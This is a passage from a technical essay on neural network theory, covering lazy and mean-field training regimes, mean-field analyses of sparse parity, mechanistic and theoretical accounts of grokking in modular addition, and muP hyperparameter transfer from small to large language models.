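To learn anything, the network has to change its output by an amount that doesn't vanish as $N$ grows. The learning rate must therefore be about $N^{2\gamma - 1}$, and each neuron moves by

$$\Delta w \;\sim\; N^{2\gamma-1} \cdot N^{-\gamma} = N^{\gamma-1}$$

The movement shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$ when $\gamma = 1/2$, but stays the same size at any width when $\gamma = 1$. With 10,000 neurons and weights of ordinary size, the movement is about 0.01 in the first case and about 1 in the second. Both networks can learn, because 10,000 tiny changes that all push the output in the right direction are enough to change it.

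The first case is the lazy regime. Since the weights hardly move, a straight-line approximation around their starting values $\theta_0$ stays accurate throughout training:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0) \cdot (\theta - \theta_0)$$

The network has become a linear model whose features are whatever the random starting weights happened to provide. How much a training step on one example $x'$ changes the output for another input $x$ depends on the neural tangent kernel,

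$$K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0)$$

When training takes a small step to reduce the squared error on an example $x'$, the network's output at $x$ changes in proportion to $K(x,x')$ times its current error on $x'$. The kernel $K$ is fixed, so theorists can calculate the whole course of training. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) attributes this result to Arthur Jacot and colleagues in 2018.

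Lazy networks can be useful models of real ones. Vaintrob and Greenspan note that they are good enough to recognise handwritten digits, and Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model (training it a little further on new data) is nearly linear. But lazy networks can't form new features, so they may need far more examples than networks that can. On some tasks, the number of examples they need grows faster than any fixed power of the input size.

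The output scale matters at ordinary widths too. Simon and colleagues reproduced an experiment in which a network with 200 neurons learned to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its neurons' weights grew and clustered around the directions of the three neurons in the smaller network. This is the feature-learning regime, also called the rich regime. When they multiplied the output by 30, the error fell but the weights barely moved. Extending this reasoning about scale to deep networks lets engineers tune a small model's settings and reuse them in a large one.

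### Neurons that respond to a shared background

With $\gamma = 1$ the output is an average over the neurons, and their order makes no difference. A theorist can therefore replace the list of neurons with a distribution $\rho(a,w)$, which gives the share of neurons that have any particular weights:

$$f(x) = \int a\,\phi(w\cdot x)\, d\rho(a,w)$$

A finite network is then a sample from this distribution, just as poll respondents are a sample of voters. *Barron Smoothness for Layers in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) applies a similar construction to single layers inside a larger network.

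During training on a target function $y(x)$, with time measured in suitable units, the input weights of each neuron change according to

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[(f(x) - y(x))\; a\,\phi'(w\cdot x)\,x\big]$$

The other neurons appear here only through $f(x)$, which has the same role as $m$ in the magnet. Each neuron responds to the output of the whole population, which the neurons must together produce. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* notes that a changing distribution is much harder to analyse than a fixed kernel, and that the original constructions did not extend easily beyond two layers of weights. Later theories do cover deeper networks. For example, the dynamical mean-field theory of Blake Bordelon and Cengiz Pehlevan follows the correlations between a layer's activations on different inputs and at different times in training. The neurons both generate and respond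 to these correlations, so the theory again requires self-consistency.

Vaintrob and Greenspan tested this on a toy problem. They trained a wide network with one hidden layer on inputs of two numbers. Each neuron had two input weights, so they could plot it as a point, and the trained neurons formed a cloud shaped like a clover leaf. They then froze that network and trained 2,048 new neurons, each starting from random weights. Each new neuron learned the task in combination with the frozen network, without any contact with the other new neurons. Plotted together, the new neurons formed the same clover leaf, and a network made from them had nearly the same error as the original.

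To check whether the result depended on the background, Vaintrob and Greenspan repeated the test with one closer to a Gaussian process, and the new neurons did not line up with it. So in this network the neurons depend on each other only through their combined output. But the original background came from a trained network, so the test shows that the population sustains itself, not that theory could have predicted its shape. The inputs also had only two dimensions, and Vaintrob and Greenspan point out that networks with one hidden layer are especially easy to treat this way.

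### Nine neurons out of 512

*A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning* (Göring, Nam and colleagues, 2025) put a theory of this kind to a harder test, predicting how well a network would learn. The main task was sparse parity. Each input had 35 entries, and the right answer was the product of four of them. The other 31 were irrelevant, and the network had to learn which ones to ignore. It had one hidden layer of 512 neurons and was trained by gradient descent with random noise and weight decay, which steadily pulls weights towards zero. Under this kind of training, the weights keep moving among good solutions instead of settling on one. In the long run, the network visits each set of weights with a probability given by a known formula.

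The formula is intractable because it contains a term for every pair of neurons. Göring and colleagues replaced these terms with the effect of the average output $\langle f \rangle$ on each neuron. All neurons then follow the same distribution $p$, and the average has to agree with it:

$$\langle f(x)\rangle = N^{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(a,w)\sim p}\big[a\,\phi(w\cdot x)\big]$$

Since $p$ depends on $\langle f \rangle$, they solved the equation by repeated substitution, as with the magnet. The solution also behaves like the magnet. With few training examples or a lot of noise, the neurons point in no particular direction. When the number of examples rises or the noise falls past a critical point, the neurons suddenly begin to align with the target.

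The theory roughly predicted how many examples the real network needed before it began to learn features. After that point, the network's error on new inputs fell much faster than the theory predicted. The prediction failed because only 9 of the 512 neurons had become strongly correlated with the right answer, and these had much larger weights on the four relevant inputs than on the others.

Göring and colleagues explain this as self-reinforcement. Neurons that start out slightly better aligned with the target get larger updates, which align them better still. This reduces the error that all the neurons learn from, so the others learn little and weight decay keeps them small. In the basic theory, every neuron comes from the same distribution and receives the same average push, so this kind of specialisation is very weak. The neurons here are less interchangeable than the atoms in a gas, which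 was also Lillicrap and Kording's worry about describing a brain like one.

The repair adds one more average for each input, the mean squared weight that the neurons give it. In the basic theory, weight decay penalises the weights on all 35 inputs equally, but in the new version the penalty on each input's weights is roughly the inverse of this average. If the weights on a relevant input grow a little, their penalty falls and they can grow further, while the weights on irrelevant inputs shrink. The neurons are still independent of each other once the averages are fixed, so this remains a mean-field theory.

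With this change, the theory closely matched the trained network's error across different amounts of data and noise, and even reproduced a range in which moderate noise reduces the number of examples needed. Göring and colleagues also proved that the new theory's noise tolerance doesn't depend on the total number of inputs, assuming unlimited data and weights that already slightly favour the relevant inputs. In the basic theory, tolerance falls as the number of inputs grows.

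This is a good result for mean-field theory, but nothing in the basic theory showed which average was missing, and the one that worked suits tasks where only a few inputs matter. Göring and colleagues acknowledge this, and they leave deeper networks and tasks without this sparse structure to future work.

### What theorists have proved

Another concern is that a network with infinitely many neurons might learn things that no finite network could. In *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, Vaintrob and Hänni (2026) rule this out for fully connected networks with a fixed number of layers, a bounded activation function and the $1/N$ output scale. An input is a string of $d$ values, each $+1$ or $-1$. The theorem is about Bayesian learning, which starts from a probability distribution over weights and shifts it towards weights that fit the data.

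According to the theorem, such an infinitely wide network can learn a family of functions from a polynomial number of examples if and only if some network of polynomial width can compute those functions with small error. "Polynomial" means growing no faster than a fixed power of $d$, such as $d^3$. For $d = 100$, $d^3$ is a million, while the number of possible inputs, $2^d$, is about $10^{30}$.

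The proof measures how hard a function is by the chance that random weights already compute it to within a given error. In a network of width $N$, this chance falls roughly as $e^{-Ns}$, where $s$ is a rate per neuron that doesn't depend on width and is unrelated to the weight variance above. If $s is small$, one can pick polynomially many neurons from the infinite population and get nearly the same output on every input. Each chosen neuron has to keep only its components along a few directions shaped by the data, and replacing the rest with fresh random noise has hardly any effect. In the other direction, Vaintrob and Hänni start from a small network that computes the function and show that $s$ must be small by replacing each neuron with many slightly noisy copies.

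This is reassuring about infinite width, but it doesn't show that any particular trained network resembles the infinite one. Vaintrob and Hänni do not claim that ordinary training finds the solutions that Bayesian learning would, or that their bounds are practical. The powers of $d$ depend on the number of layers, and for deep networks the bounds are far too large to use. *Depth Separation with Multilayer Mean-Field Networks* (2023) analyzes training itself, in a network of polynomial size that closely follows the infinite-width dynamics. However, it covers only a special problem in which the output ends up depending on little more than the length of the input vector.

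Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ask in *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training* when a few averages are enough to predict the training of a finite network exactly. Their simplest example has two weights and outputs their product $aw$. With weights (1, 1) or (2, ½), the output is 1. If the target is 2, the first network's output initially rises at a rate of 2 and the second's at 4.25, because the rate depends on $a^2 + w^2$. The output alone is therefore not enough to predict how it will change. Adding $a^2 + w^2$ makes the prediction possible, but the description then contains two numbers, as many as the network has weights.

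They get a real saving in a larger network, with 240 neurons and 720 parameters. Each neuron takes a single number as input and has an input weight $w$, an added constant $b$ and an output weight $a$. The training set has three inputs, and Wang and colleagues group the neurons according to which of the three inputs activate them. For each group they keep five averages:

$$\langle aw\rangle,\quad \langle ab\rangle,\quad \langle a^2+w^2\rangle,\quad \langle a^2+b^2\rangle,\quad \langle wb\rangle$$

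The neurons fell into three groups, so there were 15 averages. The averages follow their own equations, which reproduced the network's outputs during training to within about $10^{-13}$. A fixed tangent kernel became steadily less accurate over the same period.

The equations hold only while no neuron switches on or off for any training input, and Wang and colleagues stopped their simulation while this was still true. The saving also depends on having few groups. With five averages per group, describing 144 groups would take as many numbers as the network has parameters, and a larger training set can easily produce more groups than that.

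The 15 averages also don't determine the network's outputs for inputs outside the training set. For networks of this kind with $m$ neurons, Wang and colleagues prove that any smooth summary that gives the exact output for every possible input needs at least $2m$ numbers, compared with the network's $3m$ parameters. Here that means at least 480 numbers for 720 parameters. Such a precise limit on compression is rare. A tiny summary can still be exact for three inputs, and an approximate summary of the whole function could be much shorter than 480 numbers.

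### When a finite network resembles an infinite one

The magnet example suggests that these theories can be trusted only when each neuron is subject to many weak influences rather than a few strong ones. Sparse parity doesn't meet this condition, because nine neurons do most of the computation. Depth is another problem. Vaintrob and Greenspan say that mean-field theory can in principle describe mechanisms of any depth but works best for shallow ones, including shallow mechanisms inside deep models. A language model's ability to carry out a long chain of steps would therefore be a poor first thing to study with it.

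The simplest infinite-width limits keep the dataset fixed as the width grows, so the network can always fit its training set perfectly. According to *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026), such a limit describes wide image classifiers well on simple tasks, but its predictions are too optimistic when the dataset is large relative to the model. This is usually the case for large language models. Theorists can instead let width and data grow together, but the mathematics is harder.

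Another approach, used in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), is to start from the infinite network and add corrections for finite width, because the strict Gaussian limit is a poor model of deep networks, which do learn features. The corrections restore some of the interactions between neurons that the limit removes. *Criticality in Neural Network Function Space through Wilsonian Fixed Points* (2026) regards these interactions as the proper description of a finite network, because treating them as technical errors understates their importance. Small corrections have limits, though. *Lecture notes* (2026), a course on going from Gaussian processes to feature learning, reports that in deep networks without nonlinearities, feature learning affects the error on new data only from the second-order correction onwards. Vaintrob and Greenspan add that corrections to a Gaussian process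 help only where the uncorrected version already performs well.

A belief that Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis motivates much of this work. The hypothesis is that most practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones, much as a weather model on a grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. A finer grid takes more computation and gives a smaller error. If networks work the same way, finite size should save memory and computation but usually make performance worse. Simon and colleagues say that nobody has yet stated the hypothesis precisely or proved it. They would give it up if finite size turned out to have a general benefit that engineers couldn't get any other way.

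A network of 512 neurons learns sparse parity from far fewer examples than the infinite lazy network does. This may not be such a case, though, because the lazy network is only one possible limit, and an infinite network that learns features may do just as well. Without a rule for choosing the limit in advance, defenders of the hypothesis could answer almost any counterexample by switching to a better limit. Vaintrob and Hänni's theorem supports the hypothesis for the $1/N$ limit, but only for Bayesian learning and up to polynomial factors.

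Vaintrob and Greenspan prefer to ask which infinite-width limit explains a particular behaviour. They think it makes no sense to ask which limit a real network is in, because no real network is wide enough for the distinction to apply. The lazy limit explains much of how networks recognise handwritten digits. But when the task is adding numbers on a clock face, a network in the lazy limit only memorises the examples, and a limit in which features change is needed to explain how a network learns the general rule.

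## Modular addition, a task explained both by theory and by dissection

Modular addition works like addition on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 is 2, because the count starts again after 12. The task is to take two whole numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and $p-1$ and find $c$, the remainder after dividing $a+b$ by $p$. There are only $p^2$ possible questions, so researchers can test a network on every one of them. One group explained how a trained network does the task by taking it apart, and physicists later derived much of the same mechanism from mean-field theory.

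### Learning long after memorising

In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues reported that small transformers often learn tasks like this in two stages. A network soon gets every training question right but still fails on questions it has not seen. Much later, its accuracy on those unseen questions suddenly rises, which they called grokking.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied modular addition for $p = 113$, which gives 12,769 questions. They trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons on 30 per cent of the questions. Its accuracy on the rest stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data, then climbed to nearly 100 per cent.

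### Addition as rotation

The trained network turns addition into rotation. For a few whole numbers $k$, its embedding represents $a$ as a point on a circle, with coordinates $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/p$. The frequency $k$ is the number of times the sequence 0, 1, 2, … winds round the circle before it gets back to the start. The attention and MLP layers then combine the points for $a$ and $b$. If $A = w_k a$ and $B = w_k b$ are the two angles, the school identities give the point for their sum:

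$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A\cos B - \sin A\sin B$$

$$\sin(A+B) = \sin A\cos B + \cos A\sin B$$

Finally, the output weights rotate the result back by each possible answer $c$ and add up the frequencies:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

For the right answer, $a+b-c$ is a multiple of $p$, so every cosine is 1. For a wrong answer the cosines partly cancel. Take $p = 7$, $a = 3$ and $b = 5$, where the right answer is 1 and the nearest rivals are 0 and 2:

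| Frequencies | Score of the right answer | Score of the nearest rivals | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | −0.50 | 3.50 |

Frequencies 4 to 6 would only repeat these cosines, so the maximum number of distinct frequencies is three for $p = 7$ and 56 for $p = 113$. When $p = 113$, a single frequency barely separates the right answer, which scores 1, from the best wrong answer, which scores 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6.

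### Testing the account

Nanda and colleagues first noticed that the embeddings and activations varied periodically with the inputs. They then checked each step of the algorithm. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, were enough to approximate the map from MLP neurons to scores, with a remainder less than 0.55 per cent of the map's size. Of the 512 neurons, 433 each responded mainly to one frequency. A weighted sum of the five cosine terms accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the scores.

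Ablations gave stronger evidence. Removing any of the five key frequencies from the scores raised the loss substantially, while removing any other frequency did not. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the key frequencies, the loss fell by 70 per cent. When they removed the ten directions from the MLP activations, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of a network that gives all 113 answers equal probability.

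The 5 per cent of the variance that the cosine terms missed was mostly noise, which made the network slightly worse. Nanda and colleagues could show this because they could test the network on the whole addition table, but nobody can run a language model on every possible text.

They also used the mechanism to follow training. Their restricted loss measures how well the network does when it keeps only the five key frequencies, and their excluded loss measures how well it does on the training questions when those frequencies are removed. Up to about pass 1,400, the training loss and the excluded loss both fell, so the network was memorising without the circuit. From then until about pass 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, which means the circuit was taking over. The error on unseen questions barely moved in that period and dropped only between passes 9,400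 and 14,000, as weight decay removed what the network had memorised. The sudden improvement was the end of a gradual process that the usual test scores didn't show.

Computing these measures requires knowing which frequencies the finished network will use, and Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they could not predict when the jump would come. Their explanation in terms of weight decay also does not cover every network that groks. Their transformers never grokked without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, but Andrey Gromov, in *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023), found that a simpler network can grok under plain gradient descent. In his experiments, regularisation only made grokking happen sooner and with less training data.

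### Clocks and pizzas

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls the method above the Clock algorithm and shows that very similar networks often use another, the Pizza algorithm. A Pizza network averages the two points on the circle instead of multiplying their coordinates. The horizontal coordinate of the midpoint is

$$\tfrac12\big[\cos(w_k a)+\cos(w_k b)\big] = \cos\!\Big(\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\Big)\cos\!\Big(\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

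and the vertical one has a sine in place of the last cosine. The midpoint therefore lies on a line through the centre at half the angle of the sum, and the MLP layer has to double that angle. Its distance from the centre depends on $a-b$, so each frequency contributes

$$\Big|\cos\!\Big(\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\Big)\Big|\,\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

Modulo 7, both 3 + 5 and 4 + 4 equal 1. With all three frequencies, a Clock network gives the right answer a score of 3 in both cases. A Pizza network gives it 3 for 4 + 4 but only 1.75 for 3 + 5, where the highest-scoring wrong answer gets 0.22. Both networks answer correctly, so we can tell which algorithm a network uses by whether the right answer's score depends on $a-b$, but not by the network's accuracy.

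The networks switched sharply from one algorithm to the other as the experimenters varied the width and the strength of attention, and many ran several imperfect copies of Pizza in parallel. This makes a circuit diagram harder to reuse. An analyst who knew the Clock algorithm could correctly predict that a slightly different network would contain waves, but be wrong about how it used them.

The use of waves recurs most reliably. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports them in recurrent networks, which read their inputs one at a time. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single abstract description of all these circuits, but notes that one-layer transformers use only a few frequencies, while networks with a single MLP layer use every one available.

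### Neurons that add up an area

Neither account explained how neurons that only replace negative numbers with zero could do this trigonometry. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues had left the MLP layer a black box. *The Clock and the Pizza* described the layer in one type of network by listing its output for every input, which is no shorter than the layer itself.

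*Modular addition without black-boxes* explains the layer as a form of numerical integration. Write $u = w_k(a+b)/2$ for the angle of the midpoint. Suppose that each neuron prefers some angle $\varphi$, so that it outputs $\max(0, \cos(u-\varphi))$, and that its weight towards answer $c$ is $\cos(2\varphi - w_k c)$. If the preferred angles cover the circle evenly, the sum over neurons approximates an integral with a simple value:

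$$\int_0^{2\pi} \max\big(0,\cos(u-\varphi)\big)\,\cos(2\varphi - w_k c)\,d\varphi \;=\; \tfrac23 \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

This is the score the network needs, apart from a constant and the midpoint's distance from the centre. Each neuron adds one thin rectangle to the area under the curve. With 20 evenly spaced neurons, the sum is off by at most about 2.5 per cent of its peak value, and with 100 the error is about 0.1 per cent. Trained neurons are not perfectly spaced, so real errors are larger.

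The explanation is short because it describes a smooth distribution of neurons and treats the actual neurons as a sample from it. Mean-field theory describes a layer in the same way, although here the researchers already had a trained network to examine.

### Deriving the waves

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, started from the task instead. They used the simpler network that Gromov had studied, in which each neuron squares its total input. Squaring makes it easy to multiply waves. If a neuron's input weights are cosines with the same frequency, its output includes the term

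$$2\cos(w_k a+\alpha)\cos(w_k b+\beta) = \cos\big(w_k(a+b)+\alpha+\beta\big)+\cos\big(w_k(a-b)+\alpha-\beta\big)$$

The first part on the right contains the sum $a+b$. The second part cancels in a sum over many neurons with different phases $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Gromov used this to write a full set of weights by hand, and *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) later found qualitatively similar weights in trained networks.

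The two studies differ in almost everything except the task:

| | Nanda and colleagues | Rubin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | One-layer transformer | One hidden layer of squaring neurons |
| Loss | Cross-entropy, based on the probability of the right answer | Squared error |
| Training | Gradient descent (AdamW) with weight decay | Noisy gradient descent run to equilibrium, equivalent to Bayesian learning |
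| Questions used | 30 per cent of the table | The whole table |
| What changes | Time spent training | Amount of noise |

As in other mean-field theories, each neuron responds only to the average output of all the neurons. Two symmetries of the addition table simplify the resulting equations. Adding a constant to $a$ or $b$ shifts the answer by the same amount, so the equations separate into waves of different frequencies. Multiplying both $a$ and $b$ by the same number also multiplies the answer by that number. If $p$ is prime, this can turn any frequency into any other, so all frequencies obey the same equation. The state of the whole network then depends on one number $r$, the share of the target that the network has not yet learned.

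For one frequency in one neuron, let $\Phi$ be the squared strength of the wave in the weights on $a$, and assume the wave in the weights on $b$ is equally strong. The probability of a given strength is proportional to $e^{-C}$, where

$$C(\Phi) = p\left[\Phi - g r^2\Phi^2 + \frac{\gamma}{3}\Phi^3\right]$$

The first term comes from ordinary weight decay. The second rewards waves that reduce the error, and its coefficient $g$ grows as the noise falls. The third is an extra penalty of strength $\gamma$ on large weights. Without it, the second term would favour waves of unlimited size.

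When the noise is high, $C$ is lowest at $\Phi = 0$ and the neurons contain no waves beyond small random fluctuations. As the noise falls, a second low point forms at a larger value of $\Phi$, and it becomes as deep as the first when $gr^2 = 2\sqrt{\gamma/3}$. The factor $p$ makes the change abrupt. For $p = 401$, a difference of 0.05 inside the brackets makes one state about 500 million times as likely as the other.

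Physicists call such a change a first-order phase transition. The usual example is compressed vapour, where droplets form and relieve the pressure, so vapour and water coexist for a while. Similarly, neurons that acquire waves reduce $r$, which makes waves less favourable for the rest. When Rubin and colleagues solved the equations numerically for $p = 401$ and 1,000 neurons, the mixed state began when the noise variance fell to about 0.227 and ended at about 0.175. Over that range, $r$ dropped from 1 to 0.7.

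### How far the theory has been tested

Rubin and colleagues trained their networks on a different task, in which the target is a straight line plus a cubic function of one direction in a 150-dimensional input. They trained 200 networks of each of several sizes, and the distribution of weights was closer to the prediction in larger networks. The networks learned the cubic part from 3,000 examples, while a Gaussian process would need around 500,000. With a smaller training set, the error on new inputs also dropped late in training.

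For modular addition, they compared the theory only with Gromov's published results and found it consistent with his cosine weights. They used the whole addition table, so there were no unseen sums to test. Their calculation explains why the network abruptly switches to learning waves as the noise falls. This switch may well underlie grokking, but the calculation doesn't predict the delay that Nanda and colleagues measured.

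Vaintrob and Greenspan say the result fully describes what each neuron does, has been verified to very high precision, and predicts the fraction of the data at which generalisation begins. This claim is too strong for modular addition. The formula for $C$ also treats every frequency as independent, so it doesn't explain why most neurons in the transformer specialised in a single frequency. Rubin and colleagues chose the extra penalty partly to keep the frequencies separate, though they report similar qualitative results with a more natural choice.

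### Estimating which features form

Few tasks have enough symmetry to reduce a network to one unknown number. In *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025) try to avoid solving the equations. They consider whether each layer stays lazy, amplifies a useful feature slightly in all its neurons, or has a few neurons specialise in that feature. They estimate how the number of training examples would have to grow in each case, and predict that the network will adopt the combination with the slowest growth.

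Suppose an input has $d$ entries, the target is a cubic function of one hidden direction, and the network has two hidden layers. If both stay lazy, the cost grows as $d^3$. Alternatively, $M$ of the $N$ neurons in the second hidden layer could align with the hidden direction. Each aligned neuron costs about $d$, and relying on only $M$ of them costs about $N/M$, for a total of

$$Md + \frac{N}{M}$$

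This is smallest when $M = \sqrt{N/d}$. With $d = 100$ and $N = 1{,}600$, the best number of specialised neurons is 4 and the value is 800, compared with a million for the lazy network. The method predicts that the number of examples required grows as $\sqrt{Nd}$, but it ignores constant factors, so these figures aren't literal counts of examples.

As the estimates predicted, widening the first hidden layer eventually moved the specialised neurons from the first layer to the second. For a parity task, the method predicts that a fixed number of neurons specialise however wide the network is, which fits the nine out of 512 that Göring and colleagues found. For an attention layer, it correctly predicted how the number of examples needed grows with the length of the input.

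*Mitigating the Curse of Detail* calls its rules heuristic and leaves the course of training and interactions among many features to later work. None of its main examples is modular addition. In the cubic example, the candidate feature comes directly from the target, so the method predicts where a known feature will form and what that requires. A theorist without any idea which features a task might require would have no candidates to compare.

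### The missing theory of data

A more general form of this objection is that mean-field methods turn a distribution of data into a distribution of neurons without adding any understanding of the data. These methods may help engineers choose starting weights and learning rates, which depend little on the data, but intelligent behaviour depends heavily on the data.

A commenter on *Quick Paper Review*, an online review of the paper by Simon and colleagues, makes a similar argument. The commenter thinks sophisticated theories struggle to explain the largest language models because most of the complexity is in the data. Writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but it is unclear how anyone could work that out from the three loss functions alone. The reviewer replies that generalisation also depends on the learner, since a rock learns nothing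 from any amount of data, and asks why a theory of data should be more useful than theories of learning have been. Simon and colleagues expect the two kinds of theory to complement each other.

In modular addition the structure of the data is known exactly, so we can separate what the theory contributes from what the data contributes. Vaintrob and Greenspan say that if Nanda and colleagues had never found the trigonometric mechanism, a mean-field analysis would have produced it anyway. The theory does lead to waves when given the addition table, but the waves come from the symmetry under adding a constant, which has the same consequence at any width and any level of noise. Someone who knew the symmetry could have guessed the waves without a theory of neurons.

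Other derivations reach the same waves without mean-field theory. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates a theorem by Morwani and colleagues about squaring networks with at least $4(p-1)$ neurons. If such a network maximises its margin (roughly, the smallest amount by which a right answer outscores the wrong ones, for weights of a given size), then every neuron is a cosine of a single frequency and the network uses every frequency at least once. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies ordinary gradient training and explains the features by a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which a neuron's random starting weights influence which frequency it ends up with.

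Symmetry can't be the whole explanation, though, because a lazy network trained on the same table fails to generalise. Rubin and colleagues show that this happens because, before any waves form, their network treats the frequencies for $a$ and $b$ as unrelated and so weights $(p-1)^2$ patterns equally. For $p = 113$ that is 12,544 patterns, nearly as many as there are entries in the table, and the network would need almost the whole table as training data to pick out the right ones. The theory's main contribution is to explain how neurons can leave this state and under what conditions.

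The symmetry does not settle which solution a network learns, because it allows both the Clock and Pizza algorithms, and either five frequencies or 56. Vaintrob and Greenspan acknowledge that the theory and the transformer use different versions of the trigonometric mechanism, but say that either setting can be modified to use the other version. The claim that the theory yields the mechanism without extra work is also hard to assess, because Gromov and Nanda et al. had published the mechanism about nine months before the mean-field paper appeared. A better test would be a task whose solution nobody knows. Candidates include some functions Gromov mentions, which multiply a function of one input by a function of the other. Networks can grok them, although he found no formula for the weights.

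Even tasks closely related to modular addition can require a different analysis. Multiplication modulo a prime can be rewritten as addition, because every nonzero number is a power of a single base and multiplying powers adds their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 3 is $3^1$ and 5 is $3^5$, so their product is $3^6 = 1$. Yet *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found a different pattern of waves in transformers that had learned multiplication, and needed a different progress measure to follow their training. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) notes that the Fourier account is specific to modular addition. For tasks such as combining permutations, the corresponding theory uses matrices instead of rotations of a circle.

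Just changing the modulus from a prime to 12 weakens the calculation by Rubin and colleagues. Frequencies 1 and 5 are still interchangeable, but 1 and 2 are not, so one unknown number no longer describes the network. Ordinary language has no known exact symmetry of this kind, and a theorist would not know what to put in place of the addition table. Dissection needs less advance knowledge. Nanda and colleagues noticed the waves in a trained network and worked out the algorithm from them.

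## Predicting large training runs from small ones

Before training a large model, an engineer has to choose settings known as hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and the size of the random starting weights, and decide how many parameters and how much data to pay for. The full run is too expensive to repeat with different choices, so she experiments on small models and extrapolates. One way to do this is to use the maximal update parametrisation (muP), a set of rules from theories of wide networks for changing the hyperparameters as a network gets wider. Another is to fit a curve, called a scaling law, to the losses of small models and extend it to larger ones. Neither method requires knowing which algorithm the large model will learn, or anything about its features or circuits.

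### Why one learning rate is not enough

With ordinary settings, the best learning rate for a narrow network is wrong for a wide one. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Greg Yang and colleagues widened an image classifier from 256 neurons per layer to 8,192. The best learning rate changed by about a factor of ten, and the narrow network's best rate gave very poor results in the widest network.

They explain the cause with a network that has a single input, $n$ neurons and no nonlinearity:

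$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i u_i\, x$$

The input weights $u_i$ start with variance 1 and the output weights $v_i$ with variance $1/n$, which gives the untrained network an output of ordinary size. One training step adds $\theta u_i$ to each $v_i$ and $\theta v_i$ to each $u_i$, where $\theta$ combines the learning rate with the error on the example. The new output is

$$f(x) = \Big(\sum u_i v_i + \theta \sum u_i^2 + \theta \sum v_i^2 + \theta^2 \sum u_i v_i\Big)\,x$$

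The sum of the $u_i^2$ is about $n$ and the sum of the $v_i^2$ is about 1. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $\theta = 0.1$, the second term is about 1,000 and the third about 0.1, so the output explodes. Dividing the learning rate by $n$ reduces the second term to about 0.1, but it also reduces the third to about 0.00001, so the input weights, which determine the network's features, hardly change.

MuP solves this by setting the initial variance and learning rate separately for each layer. In this example, it initializes the output weights with variance $1/n^2$, divides their learning rate by $n$ and multiplies the learning rate of the input weights by $n$. Updates to each layer then change the output by about $\theta$ at any width. The smaller output weights have the same effect as the $1/N$ output scale that lets features change in mean-field theory.

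Language models usually train with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that moves every parameter by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. This changes the rules for a transformer of width $n$:

| Weights | Starting variance | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Constant | Constant |
| Hidden layers | Proportional to $1/n$ | Proportional to $1/n$ |
| Output layer | Proportional to $1/n^2$ | Proportional to $1/n$ |

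A hidden neuron adds up $n$ inputs. If the changes to its weights align with those inputs, their effects add up too, so each change must shrink in proportion to $1/n$ to keep the total from growing with $n$. The embedding looks up a list of numbers for each token, with no sum over the width, so its learning rate can stay the same. An engineer who widens a model from 256 to 4,096 divides the hidden layers' learning rate by 16 and doesn't change the embedding's.

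MuP also changes how attention is scaled. To work out how much weight to give an earlier token, an attention head multiplies two lists of $d$ numbers entry by entry, one from the current token and one from the earlier token, and adds up the products. For unrelated lists this sum grows as $\sqrt{d}$, so transformers normally divide it by $\sqrt{d}$. Training makes the lists correlated, and the sum then grows as $d$, so muP divides by $d$.

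### From 40 million parameters to 6.7 billion

For the largest test in *Tensor Programs V*, Yang and colleagues chose the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, a family of language models that OpenAI introduced in 2020. They reduced its width from 4,096 to 256, which left about 40 million parameters. They tried random combinations of settings on this small model and copied the best ones to the large model without further tuning. The whole search took 7 per cent as much computation as training the large model once.

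The large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a model trained with GPT-3's original settings. Across a range of tests, it did about as well as the original 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model. *Tensor Programs V* acknowledges flaws in the comparison. The model with the original settings used a different kind of attention by mistake, and the muP model used higher numerical precision because its training kept breaking down without it. These differences may explain some of the gain.

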